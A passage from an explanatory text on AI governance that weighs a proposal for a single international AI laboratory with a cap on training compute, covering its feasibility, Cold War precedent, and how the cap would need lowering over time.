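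Hausenloy and colleagues propose ending the race altogether. Member countries would ban all training runs above a certain size except those at a single international laboratory, called MAGIC. The laboratory would start with models about as capable as GPT-4, try to prove them safe, and move on to stronger ones only if it succeeded. Otherwise, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that safer designs may be less capable and that progress could be slow.

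The proposed limit is 10^24 computing operations per training run. By Belfield's figures, GPT-4 needed about 2 × 10^25, twenty times as many, so the ban would have covered models that companies had already built. The proposal does not address whether governments would accept such a ban.

Past experience gives reason to doubt that rival powers would join a single laboratory. The Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the United Nations after the Second World War, would have given an international body a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance, according to research that Hatz reviews. Hausenloy and colleagues hope that the United States and China could lead MAGIC together, but Belfield considers a joint project between the two neither feasible nor desirable because of the risk of espionage. If either country stayed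 out and kept developing AI, the members would be restricting their own work while their main competitor moved ahead.

A ban would also need frequent updating. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the cost of the computing needed to train a model to a fixed standard falls about tenfold every two years. If better methods accounted for the whole fall, a limit of 10^24 operations would have to drop to 10^23 after two years and 10^22 after four to keep banning the same capabilities. Some of the fall comes from cheaper chips, so the limit could drop more slowly.

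Suppose the members took 23 months to agree on each reduction in the computing limit, which is how long ITER's baseline had been pending by May 2026. In the extreme case, developers could by then use the permitted computing to build something that would originally have needed about nine times as much. An agreement to slow down would therefore also need quick decisions. The members could avoid most of the delay by writing a formula into the treaty that lowered the limit every year unless they voted to change it. CERN similarly uses a formula to set contributions without a new negotiation for each machine.
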